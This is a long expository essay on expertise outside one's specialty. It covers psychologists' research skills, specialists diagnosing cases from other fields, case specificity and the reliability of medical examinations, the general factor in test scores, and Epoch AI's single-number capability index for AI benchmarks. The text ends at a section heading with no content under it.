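The results are too few to show whether memory researchers and other psychologists are equally good at reading interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Participants could report an interaction only if they had run an experiment that revealed it. Only two memory researchers and four other psychologists had done so for the interaction between spacing and delay. Both memory researchers and three of the other psychologists described it correctly. Two memory researchers and one other psychologist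 had run an experiment that revealed the interaction between spacing and the kind of test, and one from each group described it correctly.

The right answer is also in some doubt. Schunn and Anderson's answer was that spacing helps more at longer delays. In the example from the 1997 paper, however, the longer gap between sessions raises scores by 18 percentage points after five minutes, 15 after 20 minutes and 16 after two hours. The interaction shows up only in ratios. Scores with the longer gap are about one and a half times those with the shorter gap after five minutes, and almost three times after two hours. A participant who subtracted instead of dividing could reasonably have seen no interaction in that table. Other time ranges may have made the pattern plainer.

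Schunn and Anderson divided the skills into general and specific using a computer model they had built of the task. The model consists of if-then rules, such as "if a variable is not relevant to the theories, hold it constant". They classed a skill as specific if its rule required facts about memory or made sense only in memory research, and otherwise as general. They then tested this classification by comparing the groups, so the argument is not circular. The classification still left room for judgement. For example, they listed the skill of avoiding experiments in which nearly everyone scores close to 0% or 100% as general in 1997 and as specific in 1999. They reasoned that any scientist knows to avoid such experiments, but only someone who knows the field can tell in advance which ones they are.

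That is a reasonable point, and it suggests that a single piece of behaviour can contain both kinds of skill. The missing knowledge can also be easy to make up for. Seven participants, including one outside psychologist, ran an experiment of this kind. Schunn and Anderson report that six of them then made a suitable change to the delay or the spacing. The seventh kept a one-minute delay and had the same problem in six of nine experiments.

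The ten general skills and three specific ones are only those that Schunn and Anderson could measure reliably in this task, so the counts do not show that scientific expertise is mostly general. They note that they did not test knowledge of earlier theories and experiments, on which specialists surely depend. They also inferred that fairly general computer programs could automate substantial parts of scientific reasoning. Their results make this plausible for planning an experiment and reading a table, but the task did not include finding a research question or proposing a theory.

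It is also unclear how far the shared skills extend beyond psychology. All ten psychologists came from the same department, and researchers in memory and social psychology analyse data in similar ways, although Schunn and Anderson argue that the two fields are quite separate, with their own journals, conferences, theories and many of their own methods. The theory of identical elements predicts that the shared methods will carry over. To show that the skills belong to science in general, researchers would have to give the same task to chemists or geologists. The performance of the chemists in the Soviet study gives reason to doubt that these scientists would do as well as the psychologists.

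Different sciences may develop the same general skills to different degrees. In *Cross-Field Differences in Creative Problem-Solving Skills*, Mumford, Antes and colleagues (2010) gave 258 doctoral students in the health, biological and social sciences problems that called for creative thought. They scored skills such as defining the problem, combining concepts and generating ideas, and found differences between the fields. The problems were relevant to the students' own fields, so the study does not show what happens when a biologist tackles a question in social science. Dinsmore, introducing a later study of scientific simulations, wrote that experts' use of their knowledge outside their own field was still less well understood than their performance within it.

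### Where the general skills come from

Universities select future scientists partly by test scores, so professors may do better than undergraduates simply because they are cleverer. To test this explanation, Schunn and Anderson divided the 30 students by their scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test. The upper group averaged 728 and the lower group 586, but the upper group did only slightly better across all the general skills combined, and the difference was not statistically significant.

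Despite that average, 64% of students in the upper group mentioned the theories at some point while designing experiments, compared with 6% in the lower group. Ability may therefore matter a good deal for understanding what an experiment is for. But both groups were above the national median in mathematics, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of ability over its full range.

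If the skills come from training, courses in research methods should improve them. Schunn and Anderson tested this in a follow-up, giving the same task to 22 psychology students who had not yet taken such a course and 41 who had just finished one. The two groups were different people, but every psychology student at the university had to take these courses eventually, so those who had taken one were probably not unusually keen on research.

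The students who had taken a course did better on three of six general skills: designing experiments to test the theories (by 0.62 standard deviations), relating the results to the theories (0.52), and keeping experiments simple (0.51). They were no better at reading interactions, although their teachers rated it the skill they had covered most. They were also not reliably better at keeping the other settings the same from one experiment to the next, which none of the teachers had covered. They remained well behind both groups of psychologists on all six skills. General skills like these may be useful in many fields, but people seem to need years of work in at least one field to acquire them.

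## Doctors outside their specialty, and how many cases a medical examination needs

Cardiologists and pulmonologists learn the same anatomy, physiology and common diseases in medical school before they specialize in the heart or the lungs. If a pulmonologist does worse than a cardiologist on a heart case, the cause most likely came after that shared training. Diagnoses are also easier to mark than experimental designs, and medical educators have spent about fifty years working out how many patients a candidate must see for the marks to be reliable.

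### Heart cases and lung cases

Remy Rikers, Henk Schmidt and their colleagues ran several experiments in which doctors read descriptions of patients, made a diagnosis and wrote down what they remembered. The best-designed one, reported in *The robustness of medical expertise* (2002), gave cardiologists and pulmonologists two heart cases and two lung cases. Both groups were faster and more accurate on the cases from their own specialty. As in the chess experiment with French and Sicilian specialists, each group was tested on both specialties, so a difference in difficulty between the heart and lung cases cannot explain the result.

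Two other experiments used only heart cases. *On the constraints of encapsulated knowledge* (Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen, 2002) compared cardiologists with neurologists, who treat the brain and nerves. The doctors studied each of two cases for three minutes, and the cardiologists diagnosed them more accurately.

Rikers, Winkel and colleagues (2003) tested cardiologists, pulmonologists and advanced medical students in *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts*. They divided each case into the patient's history, the physical examination, the laboratory data and additional findings. The doctors hardly differed in which parts they emphasised, although the researchers had expected people without training in cardiology to concentrate on the wrong ones. The cardiologists' advantage was mainly in speed and accuracy.

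Doctors outside their specialty still do better than students. Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, gave heart and lung cases to neurologists and to medical students in their second and sixth years. The neurologists were faster and more accurate than both groups, although the sixth-year students had presumably studied hearts and lungs more recently. The psychologists working outside their specialty had no such lead over undergraduates on field-specific skills, but the neurologists had at least been through medical school.

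### How large the gap is

The best available percentages come from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors and students write teaching cases and solve each other's. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) includes 166 cases that specialists had attempted in their own specialty. The 54 specialists were right 66.3% of the time, while people from other specialties were right 63.9% of the time. The gap is only 2.4 percentage points, and it is very uncertain. If the two figures are independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points against the specialists to about 13 points in their favour.

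The website is probably a poor place to look for a specialist's advantage. Barnett and colleagues counted an answer as correct if any of a person's first three diagnoses matched, so someone with only a rough idea could still be marked correct. Across all 1,572 cases in the study, fully qualified doctors did no better than doctors in training, and medical students were only eight to ten points behind. Since years of practice make so little difference to the scores, specialisation is unlikely to make much difference either.

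A direct test of knowledge shows a clearer gap. In *Education Research: The Inappropriate Consult*, 18 neurology residents (doctors training to be specialists) answered an average of 2.72 neurology questions correctly, compared with 2.04 for 24 internal medicine residents. The neurology residents' average was about a third higher, but with so few residents the true gap could be much smaller. Both groups did better on questions from their own field.

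Real patients can also have illnesses from two specialties at once. In *Sensitivity for multimorbidity*, general practitioners and psychiatrists watched eight video cases and did worse when a patient had both a physical and a mental illness. They underdiagnosed 71% of the cases with more than one illness but overdiagnosed only 7% of the cases with one. Part of this difference arises because two illnesses are harder to find than one, whatever the doctor's specialty.

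Specialists may also favour explanations from their own field. *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* reports that, when faced with an unusual case, they think of more explanations from their own specialty and consider them more probable than equally good explanations from elsewhere. Patel, Arocha and Groen describe cardiologists diagnosing a bacterial infection of the heart. A full solution had to connect needle marks with drug use and infection, and a heart murmur with a leaking valve. Most recognised that there was an infection, but all of them concentrated on the heart. This resembles the chess players who saw the smothered mate and stopped looking, although the cardiologists' familiar idea was at least part of the answer.

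### Packing biology into a diagnosis

Rikers and colleagues were testing a theory about how medical knowledge changes with experience. The theory centres on knowledge encapsulation, which *How expertise develops in medicine* (Schmidt and Rikers, 2007) defines as the packaging of detailed concepts, and the links between them, under fewer higher-level concepts that explain just as much.

In one example, a young man has a high fever, shaking chills, low blood pressure and needle marks on his arm. A sixth-year medical student explains the symptoms one step at a time. A dirty needle let bacteria into the blood, the body's defences produced the fever, and toxins from the bacteria widened the arteries, which lowered the blood pressure. A specialist in internal medicine says that the man has sepsis from a contaminated needle. The word "sepsis" covers the whole chain, so the specialist doesn't need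 to explain each step.

An encapsulated concept is a little like a chunk in chess, but it does not help experts remember more. Advanced medical students often remember more of a case than experienced doctors do, which psychologists call the intermediate effect. Students work through every detail, so they remember it, while doctors keep only what matters for the diagnosis. Schmidt and Rikers describe kidney specialists who remembered laboratory results better than students did, but only when the researchers made the specialists comment on the results as they read.

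According to the theory, doctors go on to develop illness scripts with practice. These contain little biology but a lot about enabling conditions, the circumstances that make a disease likely. A doctor who sees a feverish woman during an influenza epidemic will think of influenza, but will think of malaria instead if she mentions a recent trip to a region with malaria.

Schmidt and Rikers describe an experiment by Hobus that shows how much this knowledge can matter. He gave general practitioners 16 short cases, each with one complaint and a few enabling conditions. Experienced doctors were almost twice as good as inexperienced ones at diagnosing them. When he removed the enabling conditions in a second experiment, the difference disappeared.

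Cardiologists may lack this knowledge of enabling conditions when they see a lung patient. They learned about lung disease at medical school but have since seen far fewer people who have it, and doctors who have seen more patients with a disease can name more of its enabling conditions. Hobus compared doctors by experience rather than specialty, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

### Whether doctors reason differently outside their specialty

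If specialists depend on encapsulated concepts, doctors working outside their specialty should have fewer of them to use and should have to reason from the biology instead. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993) had argued that doctors keep their older knowledge and can use it when they can't make sense of a patient with their newer knowledge. The comparison of cardiologists with neurologists fits this prediction, since the cardiologists used more encapsulated concepts both when recalling the cases and when explaining them.

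From the other experiments, however, Rikers and colleagues concluded that specialists reason the same way outside their specialty as within it. The cardiologists and pulmonologists did not differ significantly between home and away cases in what they recalled or how they explained the symptoms. The researchers had concluded much the same in 2000, because the share of encapsulated concepts rose with training even though the neurologists were working on heart and lung cases.

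The results conflict less than the conclusions do. The 2000 experiment compared neurologists with students and included no heart or lung specialists. Neurologists could easily use more encapsulated concepts than students but fewer than cardiologists, which would fit the results of both neurologist experiments. The difference between specialists inside and outside their field would then be one of degree.

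How closely the specialties are related could explain the rest. Breathlessness can come from the heart or the lungs, so a pulmonologist has to know a fair amount about hearts, probably more than a neurologist does. Any difference in reasoning between cardiologists and pulmonologists would then be small and hard to detect with four cases. There may also have been a real difference that the experiment was too small to detect, as with the psychologists' general skills.

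Doctors who reason from biology are not necessarily reasoning like students. Schmidt and Rikers report that doctors explained 20 clinical concepts in biological terms better and more fluently than students did. Other research found that experts mention more biology when a case is difficult. A heart case is harder for a neurologist than for a cardiologist, so the neurologists may have done what cardiologists do with a hard heart case. The neurologist result is therefore weaker evidence that expertise is brittle than it first appears.

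Differences in available knowledge alone may explain the gap in accuracy. Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argues that diagnostic errors come from a lack of access to the right knowledge, not from a faulty way of thinking. On that view, a neurologist can reason well about a heart problem and still miss the diagnosis because the right disease never comes to mind.

### Why one case is a poor guide to the next

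Doctors' performance also varies widely within a specialty. Until the 1970s, researchers mostly looked for a general skill in solving clinical problems, which a good doctor would show with any patient. *Medical Problem Solving* (Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka, 1978) found instead that the same doctor did well on some cases and badly on others. The introduction to *LCS*, a paper on diagnostic knowledge first presented in 1980, adds that the major studies of the time found no difference between experts and novices in their reasoning process. Researchers therefore turned to what doctors know.

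Case specificity is the finding that performance on one case only weakly predicts performance on the next. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* puts the usual correlation between cases at no more than 0.1 to 0.3.

In a specialist examination in Australia and New Zealand, doctors who want to run intensive care units must examine two real patients, spending ten minutes with each and another ten answering questions from a pair of examiners. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* (Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two scores across 296 attempts. Candidates passed 52.7% of the cases. If success on one case did not affect the chance of success on the other, about 28% of candidates would pass both, and if it guaranteed success on the other, about 53% would. An earlier count found that 35% passed both.

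Hoffman and colleagues also estimated how much different factors contributed to the variance in scores, a statistical measure of their spread. Candidates' overall proficiency accounted for 25%. Differences between examiners accounted for 3.5%, although that may be too low, since examiners discussed their scores before finalising them. The cases accounted for 63.4%. This figure includes differences in difficulty as well as case specificity, because candidates saw different patients, which they called a "lucky dip", and some patients are harder for everyone.

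Missing knowledge is the obvious explanation for the gap between specialties, but it cannot fully explain case specificity within one, even though a doctor might know a lot about pneumonia and little about blood clots. Norman, Tugwell and colleagues (1985), in *Knowledge and clinical problem‐solving*, tested this explanation with simulated patients, some of whom had the same problem as another patient. If knowledge were the whole explanation, scores on two versions of one problem should have agreed closely. Three of the four scores correlated only weakly between versions, and scores did not agree any better when the content was more similar. Some case specificity must therefore be ordinary inconsistency, such as forgetting to ask a question on one occasion and remembering it on another.

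Doctors also differ in which cases they get wrong. When Barnett and colleagues combined the answers of two people from outside the relevant specialty, the top three diagnoses on the joint list included the right one 77.7% of the time. With nine people, it was 85.5%, compared with 66.3% for a single specialist. Combining answers would hardly help if everyone missed the same cases.

### From one long case to many short ones

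A traditional clinical examination gave each candidate plenty of time with one or two patients. Its weakness was low reliability. Reliability measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely scores from one sample of tasks would agree with scores from another sample of the same kind. In the early 1970s the American Board of Internal Medicine tested heart specialists on two long cases, and the scores had a reliability of 0.39. The two intensive care cases have a reliability of 0.42. Examiners usually want at least 0.8 before they use a result to decide a doctor's career.

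In the 1970s, medical schools began to use the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move through a series of short stations, where they meet different simulated patients and different examiners. Its supporters expected the standard format and objective marking to make the scores reliable. van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, argue that the real benefit came from fitting more patients and examiners into the same time. They compared published reliabilities for several kinds of examination:

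| Examination | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Written simulation of a whole case | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Short written cases with written answers | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Long cases with real patients | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
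| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Short oral examination after the examiner has watched the candidate with a real patient | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In the table, the long case, which the OSCE was supposed to improve on, is as reliable as the OSCE for the same testing time. Four hours of long cases would therefore be about as good as four hours of short stations, though this does not make a single long case a good examination. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against using the table to rank the formats, because each row comes from a single study and the studies had different designs. The warning is justified, since Hoffman and colleagues cite a reliability of only 0.38 for another college's one-hour long case with two examiners, compared with 0.60 in the table. Adding a second long case and four short ones raised that college's figure to 0.71.

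Shorter tasks also have a drawback. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth point out that early OSCEs tested short, isolated skills, and that mastering the parts of a job does not guarantee doing the whole job well. An examiner could get very reliable scores by asking each candidate to take fifty people's blood pressure, and still not know whether the candidate can diagnose a patient.

### Calculating the number of cases

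The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as an examination gets longer. It divides a candidate's score on each case into two parts, one that the candidate brings to every case and one that is peculiar to that case. If two cases correlate at $r$, the first part accounts for a share $r$ of the variance and the second for $1-r$. Averaging over $k$ cases leaves the first part alone but divides the variance of the second by $k$, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Reliability is the first part's share of what remains:

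$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + \frac{1-r}{k}} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Solving for the number of cases gives

$$k = \frac{R_k(1-r)}{r(1-R_k)}$$

For a reliability of 0.8, the number of cases needed is $4(1-r)/r$, where $r$ is the correlation between cases. An examination needs 36 cases if the correlation is 0.1, 16 if it is 0.2 and about 10 if it is 0.3. At 20 minutes a case, 36 cases take 12 hours and 10 take a little over three. For a reliability of 0.9, the same correlations require 81, 36 and 21 cases, respectively.

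Hoffman and colleagues estimated that one intensive care case with two examiners has a reliability of 0.27. The formula then gives 11 cases for a reliability of 0.8, which matches their projection. They also projected that 12 cases with one examiner each would be as reliable. That takes 12 examiner sessions instead of 22, so the second examiner would be more useful with another patient.

The formula also helps check published figures. In the table above, multiple-choice questions have a reliability of 0.62 after one hour, which should rise to about 0.87 after four hours. The four-hour figure printed in the table is 0.93, which is the formula's value for eight hours and is probably a misprint.

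Even a reliability of 0.8 leaves considerable uncertainty about an individual's score. The typical error is $\sqrt{1-0.8}$, or about 0.45, standard deviations. With the current two intensive care cases, it is about 0.76. Many candidates score close to the pass mark, so a different pair of patients could easily have changed their result.

Doctors can have a general clinical skill even if their scores on different cases are only weakly correlated. If they had none, the correlation would be zero and no number of cases would help. With a correlation of 0.1, the skill has a small effect on each case but accounts for most of the differences between doctors' averages over 36 cases. Burch, Norman and colleagues found high correlations between the parts of a specialist examination (*Are specialist certification examinations a reliable measure of physician competence*). Correlations between single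 cases can still be low, because luck affects a score on one case more than a score that combines many tasks. The whole examination had a reliability of 0.72, which would rise to 0.8 if all the parts had equal weight or if candidates saw more patients.

### Variation between questions about the same case

The word "case" in "case specificity" may be misleading. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman and colleagues, 2006) analysed three written examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students in Canada. Each examination had about 35 cases, with one or more questions per case about gathering information, making the diagnosis or treating the patient. If students simply knew some diseases and not others, each student should have done consistently well or consistently badly on the questions about any one case.

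About 80% of the error variance, the part of the variation in scores that did not reflect students' overall ability, came from differences between questions about the same case. For example, a student might recognise a disease but choose the wrong treatment. The variance from students doing better on some questions than on others averaged 0.1106, compared with 0.0195 for doing better on some cases than on others.

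Reading a new case takes time, so a candidate who has just read one might as well answer several questions about it. Norman and colleagues found that reliability was highest with two or three questions per case and lowest with one. But it ranged only from 0.541 to 0.579, so examiners would lose little by asking a different number.

The 80% probably includes some noise. Each student answered each question only once, so the analysis could not separate real gaps in knowledge from guesses and slips. This fits the 1985 finding that students and residents were inconsistent on two versions of the same problem. Variation between cases might also matter more in a meeting with a patient than on written questions, because one early mistake with a patient can spoil everything that follows.

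The Korean study *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* presents its results as agreeing with this line of research, but they give it less support than they seem to. Differences between cases accounted for no more than 2.03% of the variance, and most of the rest came from items within the cases. That figure reflects how much the cases differed in difficulty. Case specificity concerns which students do well on which cases, and this can vary even when all eight cases are equally difficult.

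Test designers have compromised by asking a few questions about each case. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to tests in which candidates judge how new information affects a possible diagnosis, recommends about three. It reports that a test with 60 questions on 20 cases takes an hour and has a reliability above 0.75. By the Spearman-Brown formula, another 20 minutes of testing would raise a reliability of 0.75 to 0.8.

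### What the cases are a sample of

The formula assumes that the cases are a fair sample of those the examiners care about, and that a new case would correlate with the old ones about as well as they correlate with each other. Ten pneumonia cases are not a fair sample if the examination is supposed to cover all lung diseases. The formula also assumes that the candidate's skill is the only thing that links their scores on different cases. If one lenient examiner marks all of a candidate's cases, the leniency raises every score and is mistaken for skill. The intensive care examination avoids this by using a different pair of examiners for each case.

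The correlation also depends on who takes the test. The intensive care candidates had years of training and had all passed a written examination, so they were probably fairly similar in ability. If medical students had taken the same test alongside them, the correlation between cases would have been higher, and the examination would have needed fewer cases according to the formula.

The assumption about sampling matters most when people use a test in one field to judge ability in another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two cases from the same field correlate at 0.3, whether heart or lung, and a heart case and a lung case correlate at 0.1. A test of ten heart cases then has a reliability of 0.81, which would satisfy most examiners. Yet scores on it correlate at only 0.30 with doctors' true skill on lung cases, meaning their average over an unlimited number of such cases. With a thousand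 heart cases, the reliability exceeds 0.99, but the correlation with lung skill rises only to 0.33. Adding heart cases makes the measurement of heart skill more precise, but it doesn't make heart skill a better predictor of lung skill. An AI benchmark with thousands of questions from one field has the same limitation, though how serious it is depends on how strongly the fields correlate among AI systems.

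Now suppose the examiners want to know how good a doctor is across both fields. A score from five heart cases and five lung cases correlates at 0.86 with the doctor's true average, compared with 0.74 for ten heart cases. But the Spearman-Brown formula, applied to the average correlation between cases, gives the mixed test a reliability of only 0.70, because a heart case and a lung case correlate less strongly than two cases from the same field. An examiner who chose by reliability alone would pick the ten heart cases, even though they are a worse measure of the doctor's ability across both fields.

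## The general factor in people's test scores and in AI benchmark scores

The calculation with heart and lung cases used invented correlations between fields. Psychologists have measured real ones for more than a century, mostly between short tests of skills such as vocabulary, arithmetic and memory for digits. The positive correlations that Spearman noticed have appeared in almost every group they have studied. AI researchers now find much the same pattern in benchmark scores, and some summarize each system's scores in one number.

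Test scores can correlate in the way a general ability predicts even though chess masters perform a full standard deviation worse when they change openings.

### From a table of correlations to one factor

In the simplest model, a person's score on test $i$ has two parts:

$$x_i = \lambda_i g + e_i$$

Here $g$ is the person's position on the general factor, $\lambda_i$ (the test's loading) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $e_i$ is everything specific to the test, including luck. If all scores are measured in standard deviations, the model implies that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, $\lambda_i\lambda_j$.

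Researchers can therefore work backwards from correlations to loadings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with arithmetic and at 0.48 with memory for digits, while arithmetic and memory correlate at 0.42. The square of vocabulary's loading is then $0.56 \times 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64$, so its loading is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for memory. A test's squared loading is also the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which here is 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for memory, or about half on average. Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so checking whether the model fits requires at least four tests.

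Many researchers use a shortcut called principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible. On sets of mental tests, this first component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variance. Moderate correlations are enough to produce such a dominant factor. If ten tests all correlate at 0.4, the first component captures 46% of the variance, compared with 10% if they don't correlate at all. The factor also leaves roughly half of the variation in people's scores on a typical test unexplained.

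### Why the best in one field are seldom the best in the next

If a factor accounts for half of the variance in each of two tests, and nothing else connects them, they correlate at only 0.5, so people who excel at one can do much less well on the other. When scores in two fields are normally distributed and correlate at $r$, people who are $x$ standard deviations above average in one field average $rx$ in the other. Their scores in the second field vary around that average with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

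Someone who ranks exactly at the top 1 in 1,000 in one field is 3.09 standard deviations above average. If scores in that field and another have a correlation of 0.8, which would be very high for two separate skills, the person's expected score in the other field is 2.47 standard deviations above average. That is still exceptional, at about 1 in 150, but the person has only about a 15% chance of ranking as high as in the first field.

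| Correlation between the fields | Expected score in the other field | Rank at that score | Chance of matching the first rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.47 | 1 in 150 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 1 in 16 | 3.7% |
| 0.27 | 0.83 | 1 in 5 | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 0.1% |

The value of 0.27 is the average correlation between untrained people's performance at comparing faces and at comparing other materials in one of the forensic experiments. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected gap between an expert's two fields is more than one and a half standard deviations, even if the expert lacks no knowledge of the second field. The expert still has a 3.7% chance of ranking as high in the second field as in the first, which is 37 times the chance for a person picked at random. The same correlation produces both the expert's shortfall and the expert's advantage, so a gap between fields cannot by itself refute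 a general factor.

This regression towards the average also happens in the other direction. People at the top 1 in 1,000 level in the second field would average 2.47 standard deviations above average in the first, although nobody's skill has changed. It also happens within a single field. If an exam has a reliability of 0.8, scores on two versions of it correlate at 0.8, so a candidate who scores 3.09 on one version should expect about 2.47 on the next. Part of an expert's apparent drop in a neighbouring field may therefore be one they would also show on a second test in their own field.

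The size of a gap is therefore weak evidence of its cause. If a chess master four standard deviations above average drops to three in an unfamiliar opening, that is exactly the drop a correlation of 0.75 would predict. Missing knowledge is the better explanation in the chess case only because the researchers had matched the players on overall rating.

### Whether general ability still counts among the experienced

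The psychologist Anders Ericsson, who studied deliberate practice, held that general ability matters mainly to beginners. A chess novice is limited by how well they can hold the position in memory and reason about it. Experts get around these limits with methods specific to their field, including fast access to stored knowledge, which Ericsson and Walter Kintsch called long-term working memory. On this view, the correlation between general ability and performance should weaken as people gain skill.

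Some evidence suggests that cognitive ability matters less among people with more expertise. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) describes a pooled analysis in which fluid intelligence correlated with chess skill at 0.33 among unranked players but only 0.10 among ranked ones. In another study, 67 people with varying knowledge of geology mapped the bedrock of an area, and spatial ability helped only those who knew less geology. The chess comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the unranked players were young people, nearly all the ranked players were adults, and the researchers measured skill differently in the two groups.

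In a study of 263 players of the board game Go, however, the correlation between fluid intelligence and choosing good moves did not clearly decline with skill. It was 0.21 among beginners, 0.33 among intermediate players, 0.27 among experts and 0.18 among professionals, and these figures do not differ reliably. Yet the same intelligence tests hardly correlated with the players' ranks. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that this is because the test positions were new to the players, whereas in a real game a skilled player can steer towards familiar positions. If they are right, general ability may matter most to experts when they work outside their specialty, like the French Defence specialist in the Sicilian.

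Hambrick and colleagues counted 15 studies that compared the effect of ability at different levels of skill. Three found that ability mattered less among more skilled people, ten did not, and two were mixed or unclear. The count is weaker evidence for a lasting role for ability than it seems, because most of the studies were too small to detect a decline in ability's effect. For example, one of the ten compared 27 dental students, 12 trainee surgeons and 8 senior surgeons.

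Studies of ordinary jobs have much larger samples. Hambrick and colleagues analysed data on 10,088 American military personnel in 31 jobs, who had taken an entrance test of mathematics and language and later a hands-on test of their work. The two scores correlated at 0.34 among people in their first year on the job, 0.21 in the second, 0.19 in the third and 0.22 after that. Older records of 16,058 civilian workers show a correlation of 0.20 between ability and supervisors' ratings even among those with more than ten years in the job. The influence of ability seems to drop early and then level off.

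Ericsson's good answer to this kind of evidence was that expertise requires objectively superior performance, which neither reputation nor long experience guarantees. An army cook with four years of service may be competent without being an expert, so a correlation found among army cooks might not hold among grandmasters.

The best evidence about very high ability comes from a long-running American study of children who scored in the top 1% on a university entrance test by age 13. Compared with those at about the 99.1st percentile, those at the 99.9th were about five times as likely to publish later in a scientific or technical journal and three times as likely to hold a patent. Universities select students partly on such tests, so some of that advantage may come from attending better universities. Even so, the claim that ability stops mattering at very high levels looks too strong for most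 occupations, and the studies of elite performers are too small to settle whether it is true of them.

General ability is still not a strong guide to skill in a particular job. With a correlation of 0.22, people two standard deviations above average in ability should average only 0.44 standard deviations above average in their work. Measures of specialised knowledge usually predict skill better. One study found a correlation of 0.68 between such a measure and chess rating, while the average correlation between cognitive abilities and chess skill across 19 studies was 0.22.

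### How selection hides a correlation

Studying only experts lowers correlations even when the underlying connection is as strong as ever. If selection shrinks the standard deviation of scores in one field to a fraction $u$ of its original value, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If researchers study only the top tenth of people in one field, the standard deviation in that field falls to about 0.41 of its original value. A correlation of 0.8 with scores in a second field then drops to 0.48, and one of 0.5 drops to 0.23. A given increase in the first field still goes with the same average increase in the second. The correlation drops because the experts differ less in the first field, so other factors account for more of the variation in their scores in the second.

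Psychologists call this range restriction, and they can correct for it when they know how varied the unselected population is. In an earlier analysis of the military data, the median correlation across 23 jobs was 0.26, and it rose to 0.38 after correction. Range restriction may also explain the correlation of -0.09 among the forensic examiners, but nobody has the figures to correct for it.

Selecting people on performance can also distort the relationship between the causes of that performance. Suppose that a chess rating depends only on talent and practice. Among players with the same rating, the more talented must have practised less, so talent and practice are negatively correlated. A researcher who studied only these players would also find no relationship between talent and rating, although talent had helped all of them reach that rating.

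Abilities may also be less closely correlated among able people for reasons other than selection. Spearman suspected this, and psychologists call the idea Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported in 1989 that the parts of standard intelligence tests correlated about twice as strongly among the lowest scorers as among the highest. Later researchers have argued that tests with too few hard questions can produce this pattern by compressing the top scores, so the size of the effect remains in dispute. If the effect is real, the expected scores in the table above are too high for experts, because a correlation measured across the whole population overstates the correlation among top scorers.

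### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is the most developed attempt to summarise an AI system's capabilities in a single number. It is designed to make old and new models easier to compare, which is difficult because developers have usually tested them on different benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being informative once most models score close to 100%.

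Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the index. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and $\alpha_b$ is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of $C_m$, $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

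The method relies on models tested on more than one benchmark to put all the models on one scale. If an old model and a middling one were both tested on an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one were both tested on a hard benchmark, the method can compare the old model with the new one through the middling one. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing.

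In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are equally difficult on the index, at about 145 points, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model must gain about 35 points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI reports that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, their expected score on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI can rise from 20% to 80% in about a year.

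The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to those two, so a score of 75 would not mean that a model is half as capable as one with 150.

The single number predicts individual scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions account for 81% of the variance on average. But they assume that one number describes a system's capability, and their model cannot be used to test that assumption. They say it is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The current version of the index also allows only positive slopes, so it cannot represent a benchmark on which more capable models do worse.

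The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. In June 2026 it used 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. They included almost nothing on computer security, so Epoch added 34 others to build a separate cyber index (*Domain-specific ECI*). A system whose one great strength was finding security flaws would therefore gain little on the main index. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

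Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160, but less well on the rest. Together, the indices give a small capability profile, or set of separate scores. However, Epoch rescales each subject index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they cannot show whether AI has improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering.

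### What factor studies of AI models find

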